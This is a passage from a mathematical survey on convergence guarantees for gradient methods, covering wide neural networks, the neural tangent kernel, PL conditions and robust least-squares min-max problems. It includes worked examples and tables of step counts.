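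An adversary who can also alter the $a_i$ does more damage. *Convex Basins in Single-Index Model Loss Landscapes* (Das, Chatterjee and Batra, 2026) studies an adversary who inspects the whole dataset and then rewrites both the vectors and the readings in a fraction $\epsilon$ of it. The usual convergence arguments for gradient methods treat deviations from the average gradient as random errors with mean zero. Tampering removes that property, so the arguments no longer apply.

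Their remedy, which covers phase retrieval and a range of other models, replaces the random start with a rough estimate from a corruption-resistant spectral method, computed from the leading eigenvector of a matrix built from the data. They prove that this estimate lies in a region around the signal where the averaged loss is convex, and that the region's radius does not shrink as $d$ grows. A version of gradient descent that filters out suspicious data then refines the estimate. With noise of standard deviation $\sigma$, it improves the error from order $\epsilon^{1/4}$ to order $\sigma\sqrt\epsilon$, using a number of samples proportional to $d$ up to logarithmic factors.

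## Training wide neural networks to zero loss

The convergence proofs for phase retrieval assume random measurements. The best-known proofs for neural networks instead assume random starting weights and a wide enough network, and they hold for almost any training data. These proofs explain why gradient methods still drove the training loss to zero when Zhang and colleagues replaced a training set's true labels with random ones in 2016.

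Du, Poczós and colleagues (2018), in *Gradient Descent Provably Optimizes Over-parameterized Neural Networks*, study a network with one hidden layer of $m$ neurons. For an input vector $z$, such as the pixel values of an image, the network's prediction is

$$u(z) = \frac{1}{\sqrt m}\sum_{r=1}^m s_r \max(0,\, w_r^\top z).$$

Neuron $r$ has a weight vector $w_r$, which training adjusts, and a sign $s_r = \pm 1$, which stays fixed. The neuron is active on $z$ if $w_r^\top z$ is positive and contributes nothing otherwise. The weights start as independent standard normal numbers. Given $n$ training inputs $z_i$ of length 1 with labels $b_i$, gradient descent minimizes

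$$L(w) = \tfrac12\sum_{i=1}^n \bigl(u(z_i) - b_i\bigr)^2 .$$

This loss is nonconvex in the weights and has kinks wherever a neuron switches on or off. Proving convergence by showing that the loss landscape is benign is hard for networks. Du, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *Gradient Descent Finds Global Minima of Deep Neural Networks*, point out that even a three-layer network with no nonlinearity has a saddle without a direction of negative curvature. Both papers therefore analyze the path the algorithm takes.

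### How the errors shrink

The proof tracks the prediction errors $e_i = u(z_i) - b_i$ rather than the weights. One gradient step changes the weights by $-\eta\sum_j e_j \nabla u(z_j)$, where the gradient is taken in the weights. To first order, this changes the prediction for $z_i$ by $-\eta\sum_j e_j \langle \nabla u(z_i), \nabla u(z_j)\rangle$. Collecting these inner products in an $n \times n$ matrix $K$ gives

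$$e_{k+1} \approx (I - \eta K_k)\, e_k .$$

This matrix of inner products, or Gram matrix, is also known as the neural tangent kernel (NTK). The entry $K_{ij}$ measures how much a correction on example $j$ also moves the prediction on example $i$. In the network above, $K_{ij}$ equals $z_i^\top z_j$ times the fraction of neurons that are active on both inputs.

If $K$ stayed the same throughout training, each step would multiply the error along an eigenvector with eigenvalue $\lambda$ by $1 - \eta\lambda$. The smallest eigenvalue would therefore set the speed, and if it were zero, part of the error would never shrink. The loss is still nonconvex in the weights, but the errors follow a nearly linear recursion.

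For a very wide network with random weights, the fraction of neurons active on both inputs is close to a probability that depends only on the angle between them. Wu, Du and Ward (2019), in *Global Convergence of Adaptive Gradient Methods for An Over-parameterized Neural Network*, write the limiting matrix explicitly:

$$K^\infty_{ij} = z_i^\top z_j\,\frac{\pi - \arccos(z_i^\top z_j)}{2\pi}.$$

Its smallest eigenvalue, $\lambda_0$, is positive whenever no two training inputs are parallel, as Du, Poczós and colleagues prove.

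### Two data points

With two inputs at an angle $\theta$, the matrix is

$$K^\infty = \begin{pmatrix} 1/2 & h \\ h & 1/2 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad h = \cos\theta\,\frac{\pi-\theta}{2\pi}.$$

Its eigenvalues are $1/2 + h$, for errors that are equal on the two inputs, and $1/2 - h$, for errors that are equal and opposite. Suppose both predictions start at 0, $K$ stays at its limit, and $\eta = 1$. The table shows how many steps it takes to shrink the errors by a factor of 1,000 for labels (1, 1) and for labels (1, −1).

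| Angle between the inputs | $1/2 - h$ | $1/2 + h$ | Steps, equal labels | Steps, opposite labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90° | 0.500 | 0.500 | 10 | 10 |
| 60° | 0.333 | 0.667 | 7 | 18 |
| 10° | 0.0350 | 0.965 | 3 | 195 |
| 1° | 0.00285 | 0.997 | 2 | 2,418 |

Two nearly identical inputs with opposite labels are hard to fit because almost every neuron that is active on one is active on the other. Raising one prediction raises the other, and only the few neurons that separate the inputs can move the predictions in opposite directions. If the labels agree, the same overlap speeds up training. A guarantee that holds for all labels has to use the smallest eigenvalue, so it can greatly underestimate how fast training converges when labels vary smoothly with the input.

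The smallest eigenvalue also falls as the dataset grows. Among 1,000 inputs on a circle, at least two must lie within 0.36° of each other. The smallest eigenvalue of the full matrix cannot exceed that of the 2×2 block for those two inputs, so $\lambda_0$ is at most about 0.001. *Optimal Rates for Generalization of Gradient Descent Methods with Deep Neural Networks* (2026) cites proofs that the smallest eigenvalue tends to zero as the training set grows, and says the common assumption that it stays positive may be too restrictive.

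### Why the matrix barely changes

The actual matrix changes during training because neurons switch on and off. The proof has to show that the change is small enough to keep the smallest eigenvalue positive.

This works because of the factor $1/\sqrt m$ in front of the network. If each of $m$ neurons moves its weight vector by about $1/\sqrt m$ in a helpful direction, each changes the prediction by about $1/m$, and together they change it by about 1. A wider network can therefore fit the same labels while moving each neuron less. A neuron that moves by at most $R$ can switch on or off for $z_i$ only if $|w_r^\top z_i|$ was below $R$ at the start, which has probability at most $2R/\sqrt{2\pi}$.

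Du, Poczós and colleagues turn this into a proof in four steps, first for infinitesimal step sizes:

1. With enough neurons, the starting matrix is close to $K^\infty$ and its smallest eigenvalue is at least $\tfrac34\lambda_0$.
2. As long as every weight vector stays within $R = c\,\delta\lambda_0/n^2$ of its start, the eigenvalue stays above $\lambda_0/2$. Here $c$ is a small constant and $\delta$ is the allowed probability of failure.
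3. As long as the eigenvalue stays above $\lambda_0/2$, the errors shrink exponentially, so the total movement of each weight vector is finite and at most $R' = \sqrt n\,\|e_0\|/(\sqrt m\,\lambda_0)$.
4. If $R' < R$, neither condition can be the first to fail, so both hold forever.

The starting error satisfies $\|e_0\|^2 \lesssim n/\delta$ with high probability. Substituting this into $R' < R$ and solving for $m$ gives the width requirement

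$$m \gtrsim \frac{n^6}{\lambda_0^4\,\delta^3}.$$

With this width and a step size of order $\lambda_0/n^2$, gradient descent satisfies, with probability at least $1 - \delta$,

$$\|e_k\|^2 \le \Bigl(1 - \frac{\eta\lambda_0}{2}\Bigr)^k \|e_0\|^2 .$$

This is a linear rate to a global minimum, reaching accuracy $\varepsilon$ in about $(n/\lambda_0)^2\log(1/\varepsilon)$ steps. Wu and colleagues show that a much larger step, of order $1/\|K^\infty\|$, also works, where $\|K^\infty\|$ is the largest eigenvalue of $K^\infty$. This reduces the number of steps to about $(\|K^\infty\|/\lambda_0)\log(1/\varepsilon)$, where the ratio $\|K^\infty\|/\lambda_0$ acts as the condition number $\kappa$. For the two inputs 1° apart, the factor in front of the logarithm drops from about 491,000 to 349.

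In simulations with 1,000 random inputs and random labels, Du, Póczos and colleagues found that wider networks converged faster, switched fewer neurons and moved their weights less. This supports the mechanism but provides little evidence about the width bound, which exceeds $10^{18}$ neurons for $n = 1000$.

### A PL condition around the starting point

Liu, Zhu and Belkin (2020), in *Loss landscapes and optimization in over-parameterized non-linear systems and neural networks*, recast the argument as a PL condition. The gradient of $L$ is the sum of the prediction gradients weighted by the errors, so its squared length is

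$$\|\nabla L(w)\|^2 = e^\top K(w)\, e \ge \lambda_{\min}(K(w))\,\|e\|^2 = 2\lambda_{\min}(K(w))\,L(w).$$

If the smallest eigenvalue is at least $\mu$ throughout a region, then $\|\nabla L\|^2 \ge 2\mu L$ there. This inequality is called PL\*. Unlike the ordinary PL condition, it only has to hold in a chosen region, and it uses the loss itself rather than the gap between the loss and its unknown minimum. It therefore also guarantees that a perfect fit exists, if the region is large enough.

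A ball of radius $2\Lambda\|e_0\|/\mu$ around the starting point is large enough to contain the whole path of gradient descent, where $\Lambda$ bounds how fast the predictions change with the weights. The path has finite length because the length of each step is proportional to the current error, and the errors shrink geometrically. The loss outside the ball therefore doesn't affect training.

A one-neuron network without the nonlinearity shows why the inequality cannot hold everywhere. Let its weights be $u$ and $v$, its input 1 and its label 1, so that $L = \tfrac12(uv-1)^2$. The matrix $K$ is then the number $u^2 + v^2$, which is zero only at the origin. PL\* holds in any closed ball that avoids the origin. But descent from $(1, -1)$ keeps $v = -u$ at every step and converges to the origin, where the gradient is zero and the loss is 1/2. Along this path, $K$ stays positive but tends to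 zero, and descent never reaches the global minimum.

The global minima in this example form a hyperbola, $uv = 1$. The points $(1, 1)$ and $(2, \tfrac12)$ both fit the label, but the point halfway between them does not. The loss is therefore not convex, because the minimizers of a convex function always form a convex set. Liu, Zhu and Belkin show that overparameterized problems are generally nonconvex, even in arbitrarily small neighbourhoods of their solutions. Strong convexity is therefore the wrong assumption for training such networks, however close the weights are to a solution.

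The same calculation gives the local PL constant $2x^2$ found earlier for one-dimensional phase retrieval. With $p$ weights and $n$ examples, counting dimensions suggests that the set where $K$ loses rank, and PL\* fails, has about $p - n + 1$ fewer dimensions than the whole space. If $p < n$, however, $K$ is singular everywhere and PL\* cannot hold for all labels.

For networks with smooth activations and $H$ hidden layers, Liu, Zhu and Belkin prove that PL\* holds with high probability in a ball of radius $R$ around a random start, given a width of order

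$$\frac{n\,R^{6H+2}}{(\lambda_0 - \mu)^2},$$

up to logarithms, for a linear output layer. The reason is that the curvature of the predictions as functions of the weights shrinks like $1/\sqrt m$, so $K$ is nearly constant in the ball. The factor $n$ looks far milder than $n^6$, but the required radius grows like $1/\mu$. Even with one hidden layer, halving $\mu$ therefore multiplies $R^{6H+2}$ by 256.

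### How much width is needed

Du, Lee and colleagues extend the argument to networks with $H$ layers and smooth activations. For ordinary layered networks, the required width contains a factor of $2^{O(H)}$ because each layer can amplify the deviations of the layer below. Residual networks, in which each layer adds a small correction to its input, avoid this exponential factor because each layer multiplies the deviation by only $1 + O(1/H)$, and the product of $H$ such factors stays bounded.

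Their bound for residual networks still grows like $n^4$. For ImageNet's roughly one million images, that means $10^{24}$ neurons per layer, before accounting for any eigenvalue factors. They call the widths "still very large" and note that in real networks the number of parameters, not the width, is a constant multiple of $n$. A concurrent theorem by Allen-Zhu and colleagues, for networks with the $\max(0,\cdot)$ nonlinearity, needed width $n^{30}$.

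Later proofs require smaller networks. According to *Optimal Rates for Generalization of Gradient Descent for Deep ReLU Classification* (2025), Oymak and Soltanolkotabi obtained a linear convergence rate when the number of parameters exceeds $n^2$. Kawaguchi and Huang (2019), in *Gradient Descent Finds Global Minima for Generalizable Deep Neural Networks*, prove that gradient descent can find a global minimum when the number of parameters grows linearly with $n$, and that this requirement can't be reduced by more than a logarithmic factor. The table sets all constants, eigenvalues and depth factors to 1.

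| Result | Requirement | With $n = 1{,}000$ |
|---|---|---|
| Allen-Zhu and colleagues | width $n^{30}$ | $10^{90}$ neurons per layer |
| Du, Poczós and colleagues, one hidden layer | width $n^6$ | $10^{18}$ neurons |
| Du, Lee and colleagues, residual networks | width $n^4$ | $10^{12}$ neurons per layer |
| Oymak and Soltanolkotabi | $n^2$ parameters | 1,000,000 parameters |
| Kawaguchi and Huang | $n$ parameters | 1,000 parameters |

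The results in the table use different assumptions about the data and the network, so the table does not rank them. It does show that the enormous widths in the early results came largely from the method of proof.

The network can be narrower still if the inputs are nearly perpendicular. *Convergence of Shallow ReLU Networks on Weakly Interacting Data* (2025) proves global convergence with high probability using only about $\log n$ neurons, if the input dimension is of order $n^2$. In that many dimensions, random inputs are almost perpendicular, so correcting the network's output on one example hardly changes its output on the others. The proof uses a local PL inequality, and for exactly perpendicular inputs the exponential rate lies between orders $1/n$ and $1/\sqrt n$. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has about 150,000 dimensions, so if the constant in the $n^2$ requirement were 1, the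 theorem would cover fewer than 400 random inputs of that dimension. Photographs are also much more correlated than random vectors.

### Beyond a fixed kernel

If $K$ hardly changes, the network behaves like a linear model with features fixed by its random initialization. It fits the data without learning new features, so this model poorly describes how successful networks work. Du, Lee and colleagues concede that existing theory shows gradient descent works only where kernel methods, which use fixed features, also work.

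Other ways of scaling the weights let the features change. The mean-field scaling treats a very wide network as a distribution of neurons that moves during training. *On the global convergence of gradient flow for wide shallow models* (2026) credits Chen and colleagues with a linear rate in this setting for two-layer networks, if the output weights are fixed and the training inputs are linearly independent. For networks with several outputs, even conditional global convergence remains open. *Global Convergence and Rich Feature Learning in $L$-Layer Infinite-Width Neural Networks* (2025) proves that under another scaling, μP, deep networks trained with stochastic gradient descent can both learn features and converge globally. The proof shows that each layer's features stay linearly independent as they evolve, but it covers only networks of infinite width.

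At finite width, the strongest recent guarantees require changing the algorithm or simplifying the network. *Global Convergence and Error Propagation in Neural Gradient Flows* (2026) gives explicit exponential rates for a continuous-time method that rescales the gradient, as the Gauss–Newton method does. For two-layer networks without a nonlinearity, *Global Exponential Convergence of Two-Layer Linear Network Training* (2026) proves that plain gradient descent with small steps converges at a linear rate if the starting point meets a certain condition. Some condition is necessary because, for the loss $L = \tfrac12(uv-1)^2$, descent from $(1,-1)$ never reaches a solution.

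The most general recent result, in *Convergence of Gradient Descent for General Neural Network Architectures* (Wang, 2026), does not rely on a fixed kernel, but it also does not guarantee reaching a global minimum. It covers many modern architectures, including transformers, and requires only one layer to be wider than the number of examples times the output dimension, which is 10,000 neurons for 1,000 examples and 10 outputs. The proof replaces the fixed PL constant with $\mu_s$, which depends on the weights at step $s$, and shows that $\mu_s$ is positive at every step for almost all starting points. Each step then multiplies the loss by roughly $1 - c\mu_s$, where $c$ is a constant that depends on the step size and the number of examples.

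Positive constants do not guarantee that the loss converges to zero, because the product of these factors can level off above zero if $\mu_s$ falls quickly. Wang therefore proves convergence only to the neighbourhood of a stationary point. Wang also shows that every stationary point outside a set of measure zero is a global minimum, but cautions that descent can approach that set from outside.

Some recent proofs still rely on a fixed kernel. *Global Convergence in Deep Networks via the Second Law of Thermodynamics* (2026) derives a lower bound on the smallest eigenvalue of a deep network's tangent kernel. There are now several rigorous explanations for zero training loss, but none yet combines plain gradient descent, realistic finite widths, feature learning and a useful convergence rate for general deep networks.

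### Cross-entropy and narrow networks

Classifiers are usually trained with cross-entropy loss, which has no finite minimizer. For one example with label +1 and network output $q$, the loss is $\log(1 + e^{-q})$. It is always positive and approaches zero only as $q$ goes to infinity, so no ball around the starting weights contains weights with zero loss.

The linear rate is also lost. When the loss is small, its derivative in $q$ has about the same magnitude as the loss, so the squared gradient norm is about $K$ times the loss squared. PL\* requires it to be at least a constant times the loss, which fails as the loss approaches zero. With $K$ fixed and infinitesimal steps, $q$ grows like $\log(Kt)$ at time $t$, and the loss falls like $1/(Kt)$.

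One remedy is to stop training once the loss falls to a threshold $\varepsilon$. Liu, Zhu and Belkin define a relaxed inequality that only has to hold above this threshold, and prove a linear rate down to it. In the one-example case, the constant $\mu$ is then of order $\varepsilon$, and the radius of the required ball grows like $1/\varepsilon$. This is consistent with an earlier theorem by Li and Liang for cross-entropy, where the width grows polynomially in $1/\varepsilon$, as Du, Poczós and colleagues note. But Ji and Telgarsky later proved that polylogarithmic width suffices for two-layer networks with logistic loss, using a property that deeper networks lack.

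Liu, Zhu and Belkin conjecture that many large models are in a similar situation even with squared loss. These models have billions of parameters, but their datasets are also enormous, so a perfect fit may not exist. They may behave like overparameterized models only until training stops.

Gradient descent can fail on narrow networks. If a single neuron with sign +1, input 1 and label 1 starts with a negative weight, it is inactive, so the gradient is zero and the weight never changes, although a weight of 1 would fit perfectly. Every negative weight is a spurious local minimum with loss 1/2. With $m$ neurons whose signs and starting weights are random, descent with small steps fails only if no neuron starts both active and with sign +1, which has probability $(3/4)^m$. That is 75% for one neuron, 5.6% for ten and 0.3% for twenty. The analysis is more complicated with more data, and Du, Poczós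 and colleagues cite negative results for ReLU networks by Safran and Shamir and by Yun and colleagues.

### Optimizing weights and optimizing inputs

All these theorems are about optimizing the weights, whereas an adversary who perturbs an image optimizes the input. Widening the network adds weights but no pixels, so it does not enlarge the adversary's search space. It also does not make the adversary's problem nearly linear, because a wide network is almost linear in its weights near its random initialization but still nonlinear in its input.

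The ability to fit arbitrary labels can create spurious maxima for an adversary. Suppose four inputs lie on the unit circle, no two of them parallel, with labels 0, 1, 0, 2 in order. By the theorem of Du, Póczos and colleagues, gradient descent trains a wide enough network to fit all four as closely as desired. An adversary then moves the input around the circle to maximize the network's output. The two inputs labelled 0 divide the circle into two arcs, each containing a local maximum. Unless the two maxima are equally high, the lower one is spurious, and gradient ascent from a nearby point stops there.

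An attack on a single image can also be seen as overparameterized, since thousands of pixels control one number, the loss. With one equation, the tangent kernel is the squared length of the loss's gradient with respect to the pixels. If that gradient stays well away from zero, the PL\* argument explains how an attacker can raise the loss to a chosen level, such as one at which the classifier makes a mistake. But the argument requires a ball whose radius depends on the gradient and on the distance to the target level, and the cap on pixel changes may be smaller than that radius. It also requires a reachable target, but the maximum loss is unknown, and the gradient is zero at any maximum inside the allowed set, spurious or global, so the condition on the gradient fails there.

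The theorems come closer to applying when the inner variable is a set of network weights. In a generative adversarial network, a generator produces artificial samples and a discriminator learns to tell them from real ones. Suppose the discriminator is trained with squared error, with real samples labeled 1 and artificial ones 0. For a fixed generator and a finite set of samples, maximizing the negative of this error over the discriminator's weights is the regression problem above, so a wide enough discriminator reaches a global maximum at a linear rate from a random start. In practice, though, after each change to the generator, the discriminator continues from its previous weights, which are no longer random.

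A generator can also act as the adversary, with weights $w$ that produce samples $y = G(w)$ meant to maximize a classifier's loss $f(y)$. If $K_G$ is the generator's tangent kernel, the chain rule gives

$$\|\nabla_w f(G(w))\|^2 = \nabla f(y)^\top K_G(w)\,\nabla f(y) \ge \lambda_{\min}(K_G(w))\,\|\nabla f(y)\|^2 .$$

If $f$ satisfies the PL condition in the samples with constant $\mu$, then as a function of the generator's weights it satisfies the condition with constant $\mu\lambda_{\min}(K_G)$ wherever that eigenvalue is positive. But if $f$ has a spurious maximum at some set of samples, its gradient there is zero with respect to both the samples and the generator's weights, however wide the generator is.

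## Robust least squares: a two-sided condition with a linear rate

Phase retrieval and network training are minimization problems, so their theorems bear on inner maximization only by analogy. Robust least squares has an actual adversary. A matrix $A$ holds known coefficients, a vector $b$ holds readings that may be wrong, and ordinary least squares picks the parameters $x$ that minimize $\|Ax-b\|^2$. In the robust version, an adversary replaces $b$ with another vector $y$, and the model has to fit $y$ instead. Yang and colleagues use the objective

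$$f(x,y) = \|Ax-y\|^2 - \lambda\|y-b\|^2, \qquad \lambda > 1 .$$

The first term is the model's squared error on the altered readings, and the second penalizes the adversary for altering them. They establish the two-sided PL condition for this example, which is simple enough to solve by hand.

### Solving the inner problem by hand

Fix $x$ and let $r = b - Ax$ be the residual. The gradient of $f$ in $y$ is $2(y-Ax) - 2\lambda(y-b)$, which vanishes only at

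$$y^* = b + \frac{r}{\lambda-1} .$$

The adversary pushes the readings directly away from the model's predictions. At $y^*$ the model's error has length $\lambda\|r\|/(\lambda-1)$, and subtracting the penalty gives the value function:

$$\Phi(x) = \frac{\lambda^2\|r\|^2}{(\lambda-1)^2} - \frac{\lambda\|r\|^2}{(\lambda-1)^2} = \frac{\lambda}{\lambda-1}\,\|Ax-b\|^2 .$$

The worst-case loss is the ordinary squared residual times a constant, which is 1.5 for $\lambda = 3$ and 3 for $\lambda = 1.5$. The same $x$ minimizes the worst-case loss and the squared residual, so the robust model is the ordinary least-squares model.

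The curvature in $y$ is $-2(\lambda-1)$ in every direction, so the inner problem has condition number 1, and a single ascent step of size $1/(2(\lambda-1))$ reaches $y^*$ from any starting point. In $x$, the matrix of second derivatives is $2A^\top A$, which has no negative eigenvalues. The objective is therefore convex in $x$ and concave in $y$, although the paper's title refers to nonconvex–nonconcave problems.

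Strong convexity or strong concavity can fail. If two columns of $A$ are identical, only the sum of the corresponding parameters matters, so the loss stays the same when one rises and the other falls by the same amount. Yang and colleagues also allow a weighting matrix $M$, which replaces each squared length $\|v\|^2$ by $v^\top M v$. If $M$ is singular, some changes to the readings $y$ affect neither term, so $f$ is flat in those directions.

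These flat directions don't affect gradient methods, because the gradient has no component along them. In the remaining directions, $f$ is strongly convex in $x$ and strongly concave in $y$. Robust least squares shows that the PL condition can hold even when some variables are redundant, but it is weak evidence about problems with real nonconvexity, such as perturbing the input of a deep network.

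### A hard limit on the perturbation

The penalty makes the inner problem concave. Yang and colleagues start from a version with a hard limit, in which the adversary picks any $\delta$ with $\|\delta\| \le \rho$ to maximize $\|s+\delta\|^2$, where $s = Ax-b$. This function is convex in $\delta$. With a single reading, $s = 0.2$ and $\rho = 1$, it is the parabola $(y+0.2)^2$ from the first section, which has a spurious maximum at $-1$.

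With two or more readings, the spurious maximum disappears. Suppose $R = \|s\| > 0$. By the triangle inequality, $\|s+\delta\|$ is at most $R+\rho$, and $\delta = \rho s/R$ attains this bound. The opposite point, $-\rho s/R$, can still be stationary, but it is no longer a local maximum because moving away from it along the sphere increases the loss. The maximum loss, $(R+\rho)^2$, increases with $R$, so the robust $x$ is again the ordinary least-squares solution.

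Projected gradient ascent also finds this maximum quickly. Take $\rho = 1$, $R = 2$ and step size 1/2. An ascent step moves $\delta$ to $2\delta + s$, and the projection shortens the result to length 1. If $\delta$ has length 1, $2\delta$ and $s$ both have length 2, so their sum bisects the angle between them. Each step therefore exactly halves the angle between $\delta$ and the maximizer.

| Step | Angle to the maximizer | Squared error | Inner error |
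|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90° | 5.00 | 4.00 |
| 1 | 45° | 7.83 | 1.17 |
| 2 | 22.5° | 8.70 | 0.304 |
| 3 | 11.25° | 8.92 | 0.077 |
| 10 | 0.088° | 9.00 | 0.000005 |

This is a linear rate on a nonconcave inner problem, so it is better evidence for fast inner maximization than the penalized version. But the rate depends on $x$, so a rate measured at one $x$ need not hold at the next. Near the maximizer, with the same $\rho$ and step size, each step multiplies the angle by about $2/(2+R)$. Once training has reduced the residual to $R = 0.02$, that factor is 0.99, and reducing the angle a thousandfold takes about 700 steps, up from 10. Larger steps barely help, since the factor never falls below $1/(1+R)$. Slow convergence matters less by then, because the loss varies by only $4R\rho$ over the whole sphere.

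The two versions give the same perturbation when $\lambda = 1 + R/\rho$, which is 3 in this example. A fixed $\lambda$ therefore acts like a limit on the perturbation that grows in proportion to the residual.

### Letting the adversary change the coefficients

Robustness changes the answer once the coefficients are uncertain too. That is the problem El Ghaoui and Lebret (1997), in *Robust Solutions to Least-Squares Problems with Uncertain Data*, originally studied. The adversary adds $\Delta A$ to the matrix and $\Delta b$ to the readings, and the limit $\rho$ applies to the square root of the sum of all the squared changes. The survey *Theory and Applications of Robust Optimization* (2010) gives the equivalent problem without an adversary:

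$$\min_x\; \|Ax-b\| + \rho\sqrt{\|x\|^2+1} .$$

The model multiplies any error in $A$ by $x$, so an adversary who perturbs $A$ can increase the error more when the parameters are large. Suppose two instruments measure the same quantity, so both coefficients are 1, and they read 1 and 3. Ordinary least squares estimates 2, and so does robust least squares if the adversary can perturb only the readings. If the adversary can also perturb the coefficients, with $\rho = 1$, the robust estimate drops to about 1.32.

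The extra term penalizes large parameters, much as Tikhonov regularization does. The shape of the adversary's allowed set determines the penalty. According to the survey, Xu, Caramanis and Mannor showed that limiting the change to each column of $A$ separately produces the lasso, a regression method that penalizes the sum of the parameters' absolute values and sets many parameters to zero.

El Ghaoui and Lebret solve their problem by second-order cone programming, a convex method that takes about as much computation here as one singular value decomposition of $A$. They need no gradient ascent, because the inner maximum has a formula. The later penalized version has the same name, but it lacks the effect on $x$ that made the original problem useful.

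### The two-sided PL condition

A function satisfies the two-sided PL condition if there are constants $\mu_1, \mu_2 > 0$ such that, for all $x$ and $y$,

$$\|\nabla_x f(x,y)\|^2 \ge 2\mu_1\Bigl(f(x,y) - \min_{x'} f(x',y)\Bigr),$$

$$\|\nabla_y f(x,y)\|^2 \ge 2\mu_2\Bigl(\max_{y'} f(x,y') - f(x,y)\Bigr).$$

The two-sided condition requires each player's gradient to be large whenever that player could do much better against the opponent's current choice. For robust least squares without the weighting matrix, the constants are $\mu_1 = 2\sigma^2$ and $\mu_2 = 2(\lambda-1)$, where $\sigma$ is the smallest nonzero singular value of $A$.

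If both gradients are zero, both right-hand sides must be zero, so neither player can improve alone and the point is a saddle point. Yang and colleagues show that stationary points, saddle points and global min-max solutions coincide under this condition. They also show that the value function $\Phi$ satisfies the PL condition with constant $\mu_1$, so every stationary point of the outer minimization is a global minimum. The existence of a saddle point is a separate assumption.

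The condition does allow real nonconvexity. Their two-variable example is

$$x^2 - 4y^2 - (10 - 3\sin^2 x)\,\sin^2 y ,$$

with $\mu_1 = 1/16$ and $\mu_2 = 1/11$. At $y = \pi/2$ it curves upward in $y$, so its inner problem is nonconcave. But they built this function for illustration, and it models no learning problem.

### The linear rate and what it costs

Alternating gradient descent ascent takes one descent step in $x$ and then one ascent step in $y$ that already uses the new value $x^{+}$:

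$$x^{+} = x - \tau_1\nabla_x f(x,y), \qquad y^{+} = y + \tau_2\nabla_y f(x^{+},y).$$

It uses no max-oracle, because $y$ only has to keep up with a maximizer that moves as $x$ moves. Yang and colleagues measure progress after $t$ steps by

$$P_t = \bigl(\Phi(x_t) - \min\Phi\bigr) + \tfrac{1}{10}\bigl(\Phi(x_t) - f(x_t,y_t)\bigr),$$

which adds a tenth of the inner error to the outer error. If $f$ is $\ell$-smooth and satisfies the two-sided PL condition, then the step sizes $\tau_1 = \mu_2^2/(18\ell^3)$ and $\tau_2 = 1/\ell$ give

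$$P_t \le \Bigl(1 - \frac{\mu_1\mu_2^2}{36\,\ell^3}\Bigr)^t P_0 .$$

Both errors therefore shrink at a linear rate, and the iterates converge to a saddle point. The guarantee requires a much smaller step size for $x$ than for $y$. The gradient of $\Phi$ is $\nabla_x f$ evaluated at the inner maximizer, so if $x$ moves too fast, $y$ lags behind the maximizer and $x$ descends in the wrong direction.

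With $\mu_1 = \mu_2$ and $\kappa = 10$, the ascent step size must be $18\kappa^2 = 1{,}800$ times the descent step size, and the error shrinks by one part in 36,000 per step. The table compares the number of steps guaranteed to reduce the error a thousandfold with the numbers for two simpler tasks.

| Task | $\kappa = 10$ | $\kappa = 100$ |
|---|---|---|
| Ascent on the inner problem, with $x$ fixed | 66 | 688 |
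| Descent on $\Phi$, with a perfect max-oracle | about 760 | about 70,000 |
| Alternating descent ascent | about 249,000 | about 249 million |

The second row uses the smoothness constant of $\Phi$, which is $\ell + \ell^2/\mu_2$. Most of the computation in the third row comes from taking small descent steps, which allow for an adversary that lags behind.

The bound can be far from tight. With one parameter, $A = 1$, $b = 0$ and $\lambda = 3$, the objective is $f = (x-y)^2 - 3y^2$. From $x = 1$ and $y = 0$, the theorem guarantees a thousandfold reduction in $P_t$ within 494 steps. The method takes 82 steps with the theorem's step sizes, and with $\tau_1 = 1/3$ it reaches the saddle point in two. For the sine example, where $\ell = 28$, the bound is about 10.6 billion steps.

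*Faster Stochastic Algorithms for Minimax Optimization under Polyak–Łojasiewicz Conditions* (Chen, Yao and Luo, 2023) later improved the dependence on $\kappa$. On ill-conditioned problems, acceleration reduces the computation required from order $\kappa_x\kappa_y^2$ to order $\kappa_x\kappa_y$, up to logarithms, where $\kappa_x = \ell/\mu_1$ and $\kappa_y = \ell/\mu_2$. The paper also proves that simultaneous updates, which compute both players' steps from the same previous point, also converge at a linear rate.

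Robust training usually estimates gradients from small batches of data, and the resulting noise prevents a linear rate. With constant step sizes, $P_t$ falls quickly, but only to a floor determined by the noise. With shrinking step sizes, it keeps falling, but only in proportion to $\kappa^5/t$. Yang and colleagues recover a linear rate with variance reduction, which periodically computes the full gradient and uses it to correct the noisy ones.

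The second complication is that perturbations usually have a cap, whereas the theorem lets $y$ range over the whole space. *Solving Zero-Sum Convex Markov Games* (2025) proves a version for bounded convex sets, with projected steps and the proximal-PL condition. The constant 36 becomes 160, which raises the bound for $\kappa = 10$ to about 1.1 million steps. A given capped problem may not satisfy the proximal-PL condition.

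### What the experiments tested

Yang and colleagues ran plain, stochastic and variance-reduced descent ascent on three robust least-squares problems, which they describe as having low, medium and high condition numbers.

| Data | Size of $A$ | $\lambda$ | Weighting matrix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent Gaussian coefficients | 1,000 × 500 | 3 | identity |
| Toxicity of chemicals to water fleas | 546 × 8 | 2 | identity |
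| Correlated Gaussian coefficients | 1,000 × 500 | 1.5 | singular |

The plain and variance-reduced methods converged at a linear rate on all three problems, and variance reduction helped most on the one with the highest condition number. The stochastic method with constant step sizes progressed quickly at first and then stagnated, as the theory predicts.

The first two problems are strongly concave in $y$, and they are strongly convex in $x$ if the columns of $A$ are linearly independent, as random Gaussian columns are. The paper cites an older guarantee for such problems, of order $\kappa^2\log(1/\varepsilon)$ steps to reach accuracy $\varepsilon$, which is better than the $\kappa^3$ in its own guarantee. Only the third problem needs the weaker condition, and its flat directions are harmless.

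The experiments also don't test the constant in the theorem, because Yang and colleagues tuned all the step sizes for the best convergence. For a Gaussian matrix of the first problem's size, the eigenvalues of $A^\top A$ lie between about 86 and 2,914, according to random-matrix theory. The theorem then guarantees a thousandfold reduction only after about 18 billion steps. Dividing $A$ by $\sqrt{1000}$, which amounts to measuring $x$ in different units, reduces this to about 18,000. Because the bound varies a millionfold with the choice of units, it is a poor guide to the number of steps in practice, even though it correctly predicts a linear rate.

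*Fixed-Time Convergence for a Class of Nonconvex-Nonconcave Min-Max Problems* (Garg and Baranwal, 2022) repeated the first two tests with a method that rescales the gradients. The method converged orders of magnitude faster than ordinary gradient descent ascent, but both test problems are easy.

### Imitation learning with linear-quadratic control

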